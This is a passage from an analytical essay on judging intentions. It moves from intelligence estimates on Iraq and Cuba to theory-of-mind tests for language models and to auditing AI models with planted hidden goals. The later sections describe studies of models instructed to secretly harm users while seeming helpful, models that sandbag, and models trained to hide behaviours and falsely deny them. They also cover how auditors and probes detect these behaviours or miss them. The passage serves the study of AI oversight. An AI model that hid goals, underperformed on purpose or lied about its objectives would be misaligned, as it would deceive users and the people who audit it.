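Iraq had made its later denials much harder to prove by destroying the records. In passages quoted by Time, the CIA's reviewers described "clumsy but genuine" moves towards openness that instead seemed to confirm Iraq's skill at hiding things. They added that once analysts know someone is an effective deceiver, that knowledge strongly influences how they interpret everything else.

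Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst is 90% sure Iraq has weapons and thinks it could hide them from a search 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to 88% (0.72 divided by 0.82). If Iraq could hide them only 20% of the time, the same empty search would reduce it to 64%. The result depends heavily on how skilled the analyst assumes Iraq is at hiding weapons. Analysts had based that assumption on years when Iraq really did have something to hide. The Senate committee concluded that they had explained away the lack of evidence for weapons by assuming vigorous deception, even though they had no clear evidence of deception either.

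Investigators still disagree about whether Saddam was bluffing. After his capture, he told the FBI that he had lied about the weapons to keep Iran unsure whether he had them, and Duelfer's group accepted that he saw a need to bluff. But the CIA's reviewers found no evidence of a concerted effort to convince neighbours that the weapons existed. If Saddam told no one he was bluffing, there might be no such evidence. Or he may have preferred, in prison, to describe his failure to convince the inspectors as a clever strategy against Iran. The CIA's reviewers were also less sure than Duelfer's group that he still wanted nuclear weapons, citing credible claims that he had given them up.

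The 2002 estimate on Iraq was more accurate about intent than its reputation suggests. The Senate committee found that analysts were right that Saddam wanted weapons of mass destruction, and right about his main reasons, but wrong that he was able and willing to pursue them while sanctions lasted. The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed to review the failure, told him in its letter that the analysts "were simply wrong" about the weapons programmes. An evaluator who applied that verdict to the whole estimate would also mark down its judgments about motive.

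### The target also shapes the archive

Governments that hide their intentions from spies also hide them from historians. The Soviet officials who planned the Cuban missile deployment sent no messages about it, not even in code, and carried every document by hand. Heitchue (2022) adds that they named the operation Anadyr, after a town in the far northeast of Siberia, so that even other Soviet officials would expect an Arctic exercise. A historian who found a letter from one of those misled officials might conclude that the Soviets were planning an exercise. Smith, however, sees no suggestion in Kent's article that deception misled the American analysts, who had convinced themselves, largely on their own, that the Soviets would not put missiles in Cuba.

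Saddam left even less on paper, and Duelfer's group found no written plan to rebuild the weapons. The group relied heavily on aides who said they had understood what he wanted from long association and occasional remarks. Many were prisoners who feared prosecution, and interviewers noticed that they tended to blame people who were dead or had fled. The interviewers checked the testimony against captured documents where they could, but some documents found in Iraq were forgeries, including several that suggested links between the regime and the terrorist leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. The account used to grade the 2002 estimate is therefore partly another judgment about intentions, made with much better access.

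Some of the evidence is still secret. The National Security Archive, a private group that seeks the release of government records, asked for "Misreading Intentions" in 2006 and got it six years later, with much of the body censored. The group's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) compares that part of the paper to Swiss cheese. American investigators could question Saddam's ministers only because the United States had invaded, and Western researchers could interview Soviet generals only because the Soviet Union had collapsed. Governments that survive usually keep control of their files, so the cases in which the truth came out disproportionately involve governments that fell.

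### Which signals changed people's minds?

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo studied what evidence leaders and intelligence services rely on when they judge an adversary's intentions. She used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents to examine British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. She compared several kinds of evidence, including the adversary's military strength, its military doctrine, and actions that a government with hostile aims would be less willing to take, such as withdrawing troops.

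She found that leaders relied on their existing beliefs about the adversary and on vivid personal impressions, especially from face-to-face meetings, while intelligence services relied mostly on military capabilities, which they had the staff and equipment to measure. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him that Gorbachev's intentions had changed, while American intelligence continued to emphasise Soviet forces. This supports one of Team B's complaints, that agencies tend to infer aims from the weapons they can count.

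Yarhi-Milo's study shows what persuaded people, but they may have been persuaded by the wrong things. Neville Chamberlain also trusted his impressions from face-to-face meetings, and after meeting Hitler in 1938 he thought Hitler would keep his word. An evaluator could find out much faster what an AI judge relies on, by changing the troop numbers, the speeches or the account of a private meeting and running the judgment again. This would not show whether the judge is right to rely on that evidence.

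### How much can a few famous cases show?

Kent wrote that American intelligence produced 50 to 80 national estimates a year, and that hundreds had correctly predicted what another government would do. His office wrote them, so his count may be generous, but even a much lower success rate would be compatible with the failure over Cuba. People study that estimate because it was wrong and the Iraq estimate because a war followed. Choosing cases this way makes any judge look bad. (Choosing only those whose answers eventually came out may distort the picture further.)

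Even a random sample of three cases would be too small, because a judge who is right half the time will get all three right one time in eight. The 1962 drafters also gave no scoreable probability for the missiles.

A single case can still show that even experienced people with a government's resources can make a particular mistake, and a detailed record can show how they came to make it. Drawing a general rule from one case is riskier. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden far more than American intelligence had believed. The 2002 estimate cited that experience and warned that limited information had led analysts to underestimate Saddam before. That lesson helped lead them to the opposite mistake of believing Iraq was hiding more than it was.

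## What do theory-of-mind tests measure?

Theory-of-mind tests are meant to measure how well someone attributes beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predicts behaviour from them. Most use invented situations, such as a short story about two people and a marble. The psychologist who writes the story decides what each character sees, so she knows the answer at once, while evaluators who rely on archives get only a few answers, decades late. AI researchers borrowed these tests from child psychology and have since written thousands of new ones.

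### The false-belief task

In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for the marble?

In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. A child is then asked where Sally will look for it. To answer, the child has to keep track of both where the marble is and where Sally last saw it. Sally will look in the basket because she didn't see Anne move the marble and believes it is still there. A child who says "the box" has reported his own knowledge instead of hers. Sally's belief has to be false because, if she were right, the child could pass by simply saying where the marble was.

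Readers assume that a story's author has mentioned everything that matters and hasn't lied to them, so nobody can object that Sally might have watched through a window the story doesn't mention.

### Kosinski's passes and Ullman's alterations

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 such tasks to several generations of language models. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. The first GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40%, which he compared with the performance of children aged three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, which he compared with that of six-year-olds. He argued that anyone who accepts the tests as a measure of theory of mind in people should accept that the models now had it too.

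Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly completed the story by saying that Sam believes the bag holds chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. In other versions, it gave 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

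When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 also favoured "popcorn" to complete a sentence about what Sam was delighted to have found and loved eating. That is hard to reconcile with her believing the bag was full of chocolate, and such contradictions are themselves a warning sign. Ullman first reported that the model failed on this sentence too, but later traced the failure to a stray double space in the prompt.

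Ullman thought a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. A machine that solves a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261 scores above 99%, but it has probably memorised a table instead of learning to multiply. Someone can therefore accept a theory-of-mind test for children and still doubt a machine that passes it, because there is good reason to think that people don't pass by memorising answers.

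*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 human participants. GPT models again did badly on Ullman's kind of alteration, but 757 people also tried the altered stories and failed on half of them. Some of the alterations were evidently not trivial, and a model's failure on those doesn't distinguish it from a person.

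On the ordinary false-belief task, both people and models scored almost perfectly. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony and hints, but worse at recognising faux pas. In one faux pas story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's new curtains are horrible. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer to this kind of question is always no. GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't give enough information to tell. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. Llama 2's largest version had beaten people on the original faux pas questions, but follow-up tests suggested that it did so only because it was inclined to say that characters didn't know things, which was always the correct answer.

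### Memorised stories and other shortcuts

A language model may have read the Sally-Anne story hundreds of times in training, so researchers usually write new stories to test it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty tasks by hand for the final version of Kosinski's study. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as on the published ones.

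Rewording a test story keeps a model from relying on memorised sentences, but the model could still have learned the plot. Ullman tested this with a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. But when asked about Mark, who had moved the cat, it gave "basket" a 99% probability. The model seems to have learned that people in such stories look for an object where it no longer is.

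Control stories can catch that shortcut. In the final version of his paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Kosinski matched each false-belief story with three in which the character's belief was true, then added a reversed version of each. A model had to get all eight stories right to solve the task. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each story right would solve only 43% of the tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, again about the level of six-year-olds.

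Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, welcomed the controls but wanted more, especially for associative learning (learned links between cues and answers). Researchers who study animals face the same problem and have gradually built a case from many different tests. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models and found that larger ones responded more to what a character could be expected to know. The statistics of language did not fully explain the same effect in people.

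For an evaluator, a shortcut is harmless as long as it keeps giving right answers, but an agent with something to hide has a reason to look for cases where it gives wrong ones.

### How newer models score

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a much broader test, with 8,513 multiple-choice items of 46 kinds. Topics include false beliefs, white lies, hidden emotions and what someone can see from where they are standing. Among the 22 models tested, Llama 2 models from 2023 got roughly half the items right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, from late 2025, got more than 80%.

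Models answer most items in the familiar kinds of task correctly 90–100% of the time, so these tasks no longer separate good models from better ones. The newly added kinds are harder. Models did worst on questions about what another person perceives, with a median score of about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. People found these questions so easy that the annotators agreed on every answer. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but 62% on judging whether someone knows about a thing they have or haven't seen, which young children usually master earlier than hidden emotions.

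Models might have scored higher if they had reasoned first, but the prompt told them to give the letter of their answer directly. The selection of items may have raised some scores. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the items from human examples, and where its answer differed from the annotators', an expert revised or discarded the item. This may have removed some questions that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong.

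The average also hides how models did in the category closest to intention judgments. Models did noticeably worse on some tasks, including a new one about harmful intentions, than on others in the same category. A developer who wants a model to judge intentions should look at the score on that task before the overall score.

### Answering a question and acting on the answer

Most theory-of-mind tests made of questions measure only what Matthew Riemer and colleagues called literal theory of mind, the ability to track or predict what others think and do. Their 2024 paper, which argued that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken, distinguished this from functional theory of mind, the ability to use those inferences to make sensible decisions. An AI assistant has only the literal kind if it can say, when asked, that a colleague hasn't heard about a change to a meeting, but never tells her.

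In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) measured both with matching tasks. In the acting version, a model has to give characters particular beliefs by moving them and objects between rooms. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, it can bring both of them there, send Liam out and then send Ava somewhere else. In the answering version, the model reads a story that ends in the same state and passes only if it answers every question about it correctly. The table gives the pass rates on 440 tasks involving false beliefs.

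| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

On questions alone, GPT-5 looks like the weakest of the four models, but when it had to act, it was far ahead of the others and the only one to beat the human participants. Its wrong answers also did little to predict where it would fail in acting. It achieved 73% of the goals whose questions it had got wrong and 82% of the others. Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks presented in that form.

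An AI judge mostly answers questions, so the gap matters less for it than for an agent. The gap matters more when the judge has to decide what to ask next or which evidence would distinguish between two intentions.

Good results in games can also be misleading evidence of theory of mind. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played repeated games against computer opponents that adapted to them. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in one game and did better than people at rock-paper-scissors. In the first game, the researchers also told some other models to predict the opponent's choice before choosing. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 14.2 to 22.4, yet its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped Gemini by making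 it less predictable, without making it better at reading its opponent.

### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a test that is very different from the familiar stories. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word without communicating. To do this, they have to find a Schelling point, a choice that each expects the other to find obvious. For example, a tailor and a surgeon get the words *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*.

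The best choice depends on who knows what. Both players always know how much the other has been told.

| What the players know | Expected word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both |
| The tailor knows about the surgeon, but not the reverse | Scalpel | The surgeon has only surgery to go on |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It favours neither |

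In the second case, the tailor has to ignore both *fabric* and the tempting compromise *stitches*, because the surgeon doesn't know she is playing with a tailor.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten such pairs of professions, with three versions of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the expected word almost every time in the first two cases. Most other models found it only about 20–30% of the time in the second case, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for how little the other knew. When neither player knew the other's profession, nearly every model failed unless prompted to consider the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. In another example of Riemer's gap, models sometimes tracked both players' knowledge correctly in their written reasoning but still chose different words.

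This test is harder to pass by recalling a plot, but it has only ten scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them. Gemini also classified every model's reasoning, including its own. Most of the other models were small open ones, so the results provide little evidence of how leading models compare. Rocca and colleagues didn't test people, who might also find the third case hard.

In that case, a tailor who sees *scalpel* and *stitches* on the list could reasonably guess that the other player is a surgeon. If the surgeon likewise guesses that the other player is a tailor, both may choose *stitches*. They would win, but Rocca and colleagues, who expected *bicycle*, would count the match as accidental. The game's rules determine whether the players win, but the researchers still decided which wins showed good reasoning.

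### Where the right answer comes from

A story's author can decide what Sally believes. It is harder to say how sure Lisa should be that Jill's curtains are old, or what a real person was thinking during a conversation. Researchers who test models on these harder questions need another source of correct answers.

One source of reference answers is a human judge with more information than the model. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used six recorded conversations in which a searcher walked through a building while a director with an incomplete map gave instructions by voice. Models had to work out each person's beliefs and goals from the transcript. Two annotators produced the reference answers after watching video from the searcher's head camera. The video can prove that the searcher was in room 3 when the transcript suggested room 2, but not where she thought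 she was. The annotators also discussed their disagreements until none were left, so their final agreement of 100% doesn't measure how often two people would independently reach the same answer.

Another source is an ideal observer, a program that calculates how strongly the evidence supports each possible answer, given explicit assumptions about how people behave. It can't establish what the person really believed, but it can show that a judge who is 95% sure should be only 60% sure. An answer key that only marks answers right or wrong can't show this.

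### The maze and the keys

In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built such an observer for a small puzzle. An animated player walks through a maze to reach one of four gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Keys of the right colour may be in boxes, and the player can't see inside a box until she opens it. People watching don't know which gem she wants or where she thinks the keys are.

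Planning means working out what to do, given a goal and some beliefs. Inverse planning reverses this by working out which goals and beliefs would have led someone to do what they did. The program does this in four steps.

1. It lists every combination of a goal, a real arrangement of keys and a starting belief about that arrangement. To keep the list short, it divides each belief into three equal shares. If one key could be in any of three boxes, there are ten ways to distribute the shares.
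2. For each combination, it estimates the cost Q of reaching the goal after each possible move, given what the player believes. The probability of a move is proportional to exp(−βQ), so cheap moves are likelier than expensive ones. The number β says how reliably the player chooses the cheaper move.
3. When the player opens a box, the program removes from her belief every arrangement that she can now see is false.
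4. It raises the probability of the combinations that made her actual moves likely and lowers the rest. It can then rate a sentence such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty" by how well it fits the combinations that remain.

A single move can be evidence of what a player believes. In an invented example, a player needs a key that is in box 2 or box 3, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to believe it is in either one. Walking towards the box she believes in takes 6 steps in all, and starting towards the other takes 10. With β at 0.5, she chooses the shorter route 88% of the time. If she sets off towards box 2, the observer should be 88% sure that she thinks the key is there.

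If she is careless (β = 0.1), the same walk supports only 60% confidence. If she prefers inefficient routes (β = −0.5), the observer should be 88% sure that she believes the key is in box 3. This is a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The observer cannot tell from the walk alone which β is right, so even an ideal observer's answer is correct only if its assumptions about the player are correct.

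Ying and colleagues compared the program with people. One group watched the animations and wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, and about 200 others rated how likely a selection of those sentences were to be true. In one maze, the player first walks away from box 3, and both people and the program rate it more likely than not that she believes it is empty. She then finds nothing in box 2 and turns back towards box 3. Both become less confident that she now thinks box 3 is empty. She might have gone to box 2 first just because it seemed more promising, so they also become less confident, though by a smaller amount, that she thought box 3 was empty at the start.

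Across all the rated sentences, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A simplified program that assumed the player already knew where the keys were reached only 0.10. GPT-4o, the better of two language models tested, reached at most 0.52, even when given a written account of the player's moves and examples of human ratings. It often gave high ratings to sentences that people found unlikely. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

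The program matches the human ratings closely partly because the researchers adjusted it to fit them, including how sure someone must be before "believes" or "might" applies. People and the program could also share a mistaken assumption, so their agreement doesn't show that the program is right about the player. But the program does provide a reference answer with every assumption written down, so an evaluator can change one and see how that affects the grade.

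The calculation also depends on a complete list of possible goals and beliefs, which nobody could write for a government. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation doesn't scale well even to larger puzzles.

### Predicting how sure other people are

Tests can also ask real people about their own states of mind. *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (Sicilia and Alikhani, 2025) gave eight models transcripts of conversations and asked how certain a speaker was about something, such as being satisfied with a deal. In two of the three collections, the correct answers came from the speakers' own ratings afterwards.

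The researchers measured success by explained variance, which is 0% for always predicting the average and 100% for perfect predictions. The models' raw predictions were much worse than always predicting the average. After the researchers used 100 examples to rescale the predictions, the best model did slightly better than that baseline.

| Conversations | Source of the reference answer | Best model |
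|---|---|---|
| Strangers getting to know each other | Speakers' own ratings | 2.3% |
| Negotiations over camping supplies | Speakers' own ratings | 3.9% |
| Bookings for hotels, restaurants and the like | Outside readers' ratings | 6.8% |

These scores are very low, but people didn't do much better. The strangers' own guesses about how much their partners liked them explained 2.7%. Perhaps the conversations contain little information about how much the partners liked each other, in which case even an excellent judge would score badly. Without an estimate of the best possible score, an evaluator can't tell whether a low score is due to a poor judge or a hard question.

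Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that negotiations are harder than bookings because negotiators hide what they want in order to get a better deal, whereas someone booking a hotel has every reason to be clear. This is plausible, but the reference answers for bookings came from people who judged the customer's satisfaction from outside. It may be easier for a model to match another outside reader's judgment than to identify what the speaker felt, whether or not anyone is hiding anything.

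The reference answers are also weak because the speakers never stated a probability. They rated their satisfaction or liking on a short scale, and the researchers converted each rating to a probability by comparing it with everyone else's. The result can misrepresent how certain a speaker was, since she may be entirely sure that she is only moderately satisfied.

### What a high score supports

A model that does well on false-belief stories can work out what someone believes from a complete and honest description of what they saw. Any judge of intentions needs this ability, and a model without it is unlikely to do better when the description is incomplete or dishonest. But most of these tests concern beliefs, and success on them doesn't show that a model can infer what someone is trying to achieve. Slater and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

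Concealment also removes the accurate description of events that a false-belief task provides. A task based on the Cuban missile crisis would begin by saying that the ships were carrying missiles and that the Americans didn't know. A model could then answer questions about what each side believed. The analysts of September 1962 had no such description and were still trying to find out what was on the ships.

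The maze example also assumes an honest player, who walks towards the box she wants to open. If she knew someone was watching and wanted to hide her plan, she could start towards box 2 while believing that the key was in box 3, and the observer in the example would be 88% sure of the wrong answer. A better observer would have to consider whether she might be trying to mislead it, and how well she understood it. Games with hidden roles include players who do deceive, but the correct answer is still known.

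A judge in a real case must also recognise when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. GPT-4 lost marks for replying that the story didn't say whether Lisa knew about the curtains. That reply was overcautious in a story with a reliable narrator, but it may be the best answer when the only account comes from someone with a reason to mislead. If that answer is always wrong on a test, the test can't show whether a model gives it at the right times.

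## What do hidden-role games and planted goals show?

In story tests, the AI judge gets its information from an honest narrator. To test the judge against someone who may want to mislead it, an experimenter can write a goal on a card, seal a copy in an envelope and give the card to a player. The player acts on the goal, the judge says what it thinks the goal is, and the experimenter opens the envelope to check. The player can be a person, a model with a secret instruction, or a model that acquired a hidden objective in training.

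### Guessing what other players are up to

In the game Avalon, loyal players try to complete quests, while evil players pretend to be loyal and try to make the quests fail. In *InterIntent*, Liu, Anand and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play in groups of five, with two evil players in each. Before speaking, each player chose two or three intentions from a fixed list, such as casting doubt on someone whose last quest had failed. These choices served as the correct answers when the models and three master's students later tried to infer the intentions from what the players had said.

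The models chose their own intentions well, in the limited sense that annotators found about 88% of the choices consistent with the facts of the game and the player's role. They were much worse at guessing other players' intentions. On a scale where 100 means naming all the right intentions and no wrong ones, GPT-4 scored 46–47 and the students 61–65, a gap that Liu and colleagues put at 20%. Both models date from 2023, so the gap may not hold for current models.

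The answer key has a weakness that newer models won't fix. A player could choose one intention and then say something that served another. Annotators thought that only 65% of GPT-4's speeches, and 48% of GPT-3.5's, carried out the chosen intention well. If a player chooses to defend itself but then attacks someone else, a guesser who understands the speech perfectly will be marked wrong.

Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, used a simpler game to study what they call attributional inference, working out the intention behind an action and then reasoning from it. Five of the six players get the same secret word, such as *banana*, and the spy gets a different one, such as *apple*. Nobody knows who has the different word. In each round, the players each describe their word in a sentence and vote someone out. The spy wins by surviving to the last two.

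Plain agents won 9.58% of their games as the spy. Agents that first inferred everyone's role won 13.75%, and agents that also used logic-checking software won 17.08%. Inferring roles seems to help, but part of the difference arises because each kind of agent played only against the other two kinds, so the plain spies faced the strongest opponents. Even the best spies did badly, since a spy would have survived about a third of the time if the players had voted at random.

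The game also forbids false descriptions. That suits a study of logical inference, but it makes the game much less useful for testing judgments about people who lie.

### Reading a secret instruction

In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told Olmo 3, a small open model, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so, and should therefore act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram removed answers that visibly hinted at the secret and found it very hard to see anything sinister in the rest.

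Other models also failed to detect anything when Amram asked them which instruction was behind the answers. Amram succeeded with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. The method has four steps.

1. Write a short description of the assistant for each hypothesis. One says that it secretly wants to harm the user, and the other just says that it replies to messages.
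2. Put each description in front of the same question, and have the base model calculate how probable the actual answer is as the next piece of text.
3. Subtract one log-probability from the other: Λ(x) = log P(x | harmful) − log P(x | ordinary). A positive result favours the harmful hypothesis.
4. Add up the results for 30 answers.

A single answer is weak evidence, but small differences add up over many answers. When Amram compared secret harm with a secret wish for friendship, one of the harmful model's answers scored +0.7, meaning the base model assigned it about twice the probability under the harmful description. A batch of 30 answers from the secretly harmful model outscored a batch from an ordinary one 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.94), where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 got 48% when asked directly, and the model that had written the answers got 36%.

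The method can only choose among hypotheses that someone has written down. Given 30 answers and six possible instructions, it picked the right instruction 56% of the time, against 17% for guessing. It would still have picked one of the six if the real instruction had not been among them. A vaguer description, "has a hidden intention", doesn't solve this, because it separated the harmful model from an ordinary one but also flagged a model that Amram had told to love owls and to show it.

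Innocence is hard to include as a hypothesis. Amram had to leave "helpful, harmless and honest" off the list of six hypotheses because, under the base model, that description best explains almost anything an assistant writes. The totals also overstate the evidence, and correcting them requires samples from the suspect model under each hypothesis.

It is also somewhat unclear what the method detects. When Amram gave the secretly harmful model chances to do harm, it was no more harmful than a model without the instruction. Amram then trained fresh copies of Olmo on the secretly harmful model's innocent-looking answers. These copies had no secret instruction and behaved no worse than copies trained on ordinary answers, yet the method told the two groups apart 94% of the time. The method can evidently detect which instruction shaped a text, even if that instruction makes no difference to what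 the model would do.

### Asking the user

Most chatbot users leave things out without trying to hide them. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether asking questions helps, using 500 planning puzzles about tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In one example, the user wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the robot's grip, but mentions only the first. The model sees the user's plan, which is based on mistaken beliefs about the starting position, and has to name every part of the goal without adding anything.

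None of the models asked a question unless told to. In a second experiment, the researchers told them to ask questions, and a DeepSeek model that knew the goal played the user and answered them. The table shows the share of puzzles that each of two models got completely right.

| Puzzle | Gemma 4, without questions | Gemma 4, with questions | Qwen3.5, without questions | Qwen3.5, with questions |
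|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog (deliveries) | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite (taking images) | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking the user questions helped a lot in the blocks puzzles and hardly anywhere else. In the rover puzzles, the share of Qwen3.5's answers that included goals the user didn't have rose from 5% without questions to 34% with them. This may be partly due to the replies from DeepSeek, which simulated the user. It sometimes recited the entire goal, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes mixed in false statements. The extra testimony made some judgments worse even though nobody in this experiment was trying to deceive anyone.

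### Auditing models with a hidden objective

Auditing games are closer to the situation developers worry about. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another team tries to find it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how training scored the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. But the game included no innocent models, so no team could falsely accuse one.

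In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding an ability by doing badly on tests. Two were, and the other three were innocent but had odd habits. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had judged only one model correctly. They accused all three innocent models and missed one of the guilty ones, so random guessing would probably have done better. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, they caught the one they had missed but still got only two of the five right. One team and five models are too few to establish an error rate, but the results show that harmless models can look suspicious to people searching for a guilty one.

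AuditBench uses an AI investigator, which can repeat the game many times. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had another model write many texts for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

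Those figures are generous, because every model had something to find and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. One tool altered the models' internal activity to try to make them more honest, but it often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

Auditors can also ask a model whether it has a certain goal, then test whether its denial is a lie. To check whether such a test works, researchers need models that know they have the goal they deny. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of models used for this purpose and found little evidence that the models in most of them had this knowledge. A model may have learned a habit, and learned to deny it, without believing that the denial is false.

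Cooney and colleagues then built 13 models that deny something in their answers but admit it in their written reasoning. Three detectors that don't read the reasoning had been 81–85% accurate on models told to lie, but were only 50–65% accurate on these models, where guessing would score 50%. A judge that did read the reasoning reached 82%, partly because the team had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie. They acknowledge that this problem is hard to avoid, because a lie that no method can detect never gets into the test.

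Detectors have since improved. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on eight models, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. Each model falsely denied its own goal and truthfully denied goals it didn't have. On five of the models, the probes scored a lie as more deceptive than an honest denial at least 90% of the time. On the other three, they did so 63% to 83% of the time.

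The eighth model steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and behaved normally with users of a free version. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers and wrongly flagged 2% of its honest ones. It flagged only 2% of the same false denials when the model made them to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free version, may in some sense believe it has no such goal. If so, the probe was right both times, but an auditor who had tested only the free version would have cleared the model.

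### From planted goals to real ones

A planted goal usually comes from a short list. The spy game has two roles, and Amram's hardest test had six instructions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews other detectors of unusual behaviour and finds that they work only if the auditor already knows which behaviour to look for. Its own method avoids this requirement but needs a clean model to compare with the suspect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another way to bring out a behaviour without knowing what triggers it, though nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods.

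With a real government, there is no list of possible intentions to choose from and no copy without the hidden goal to compare it with. A judge that has learned to choose between attack, coercion and military exercise may do very well on cases where one of the three is always right, but it will confidently give a wrong answer if State A has massed its troops mainly to impress its own voters.

How a goal is planted also strongly affects whether an investigator finds it. The models in AuditBench share the same 14 behaviours but were trained differently. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the training method that was easiest to investigate and 22.2% with the hardest, a bigger difference than the best tool made.

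Goals that nobody planted could be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviour unusually easy to spot. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models never had to reason about underperforming, so they didn't leave the written plan that a model working out the strategy for itself might leave. No capable model is known to have developed a hidden goal on its own, so nobody can say which effect is larger.

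### When hostile intent is rare

Hidden goals are far more common in tests than in real life. Two of Taylor's five models had hidden goals, as did all 56 in AuditBench. By contrast, thieves are presumably a small minority of the people who ask a chatbot how to open a locked car.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of hostile cases and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. The table shows what happens when it examines 100,000 cases.

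| Hostile cases | Hostile cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Its alarm multiplies the odds of hostile intent by 18 (0.90 divided by 0.05), which raises even odds to 18 to 1 but odds of 1 to 999 to only 18 to 999. The same applies to an AI judge's probabilities. A judge that is well calibrated on a test where half the cases are hostile may give a probability of 95% when the same evidence would justify less than 2% in ordinary use.

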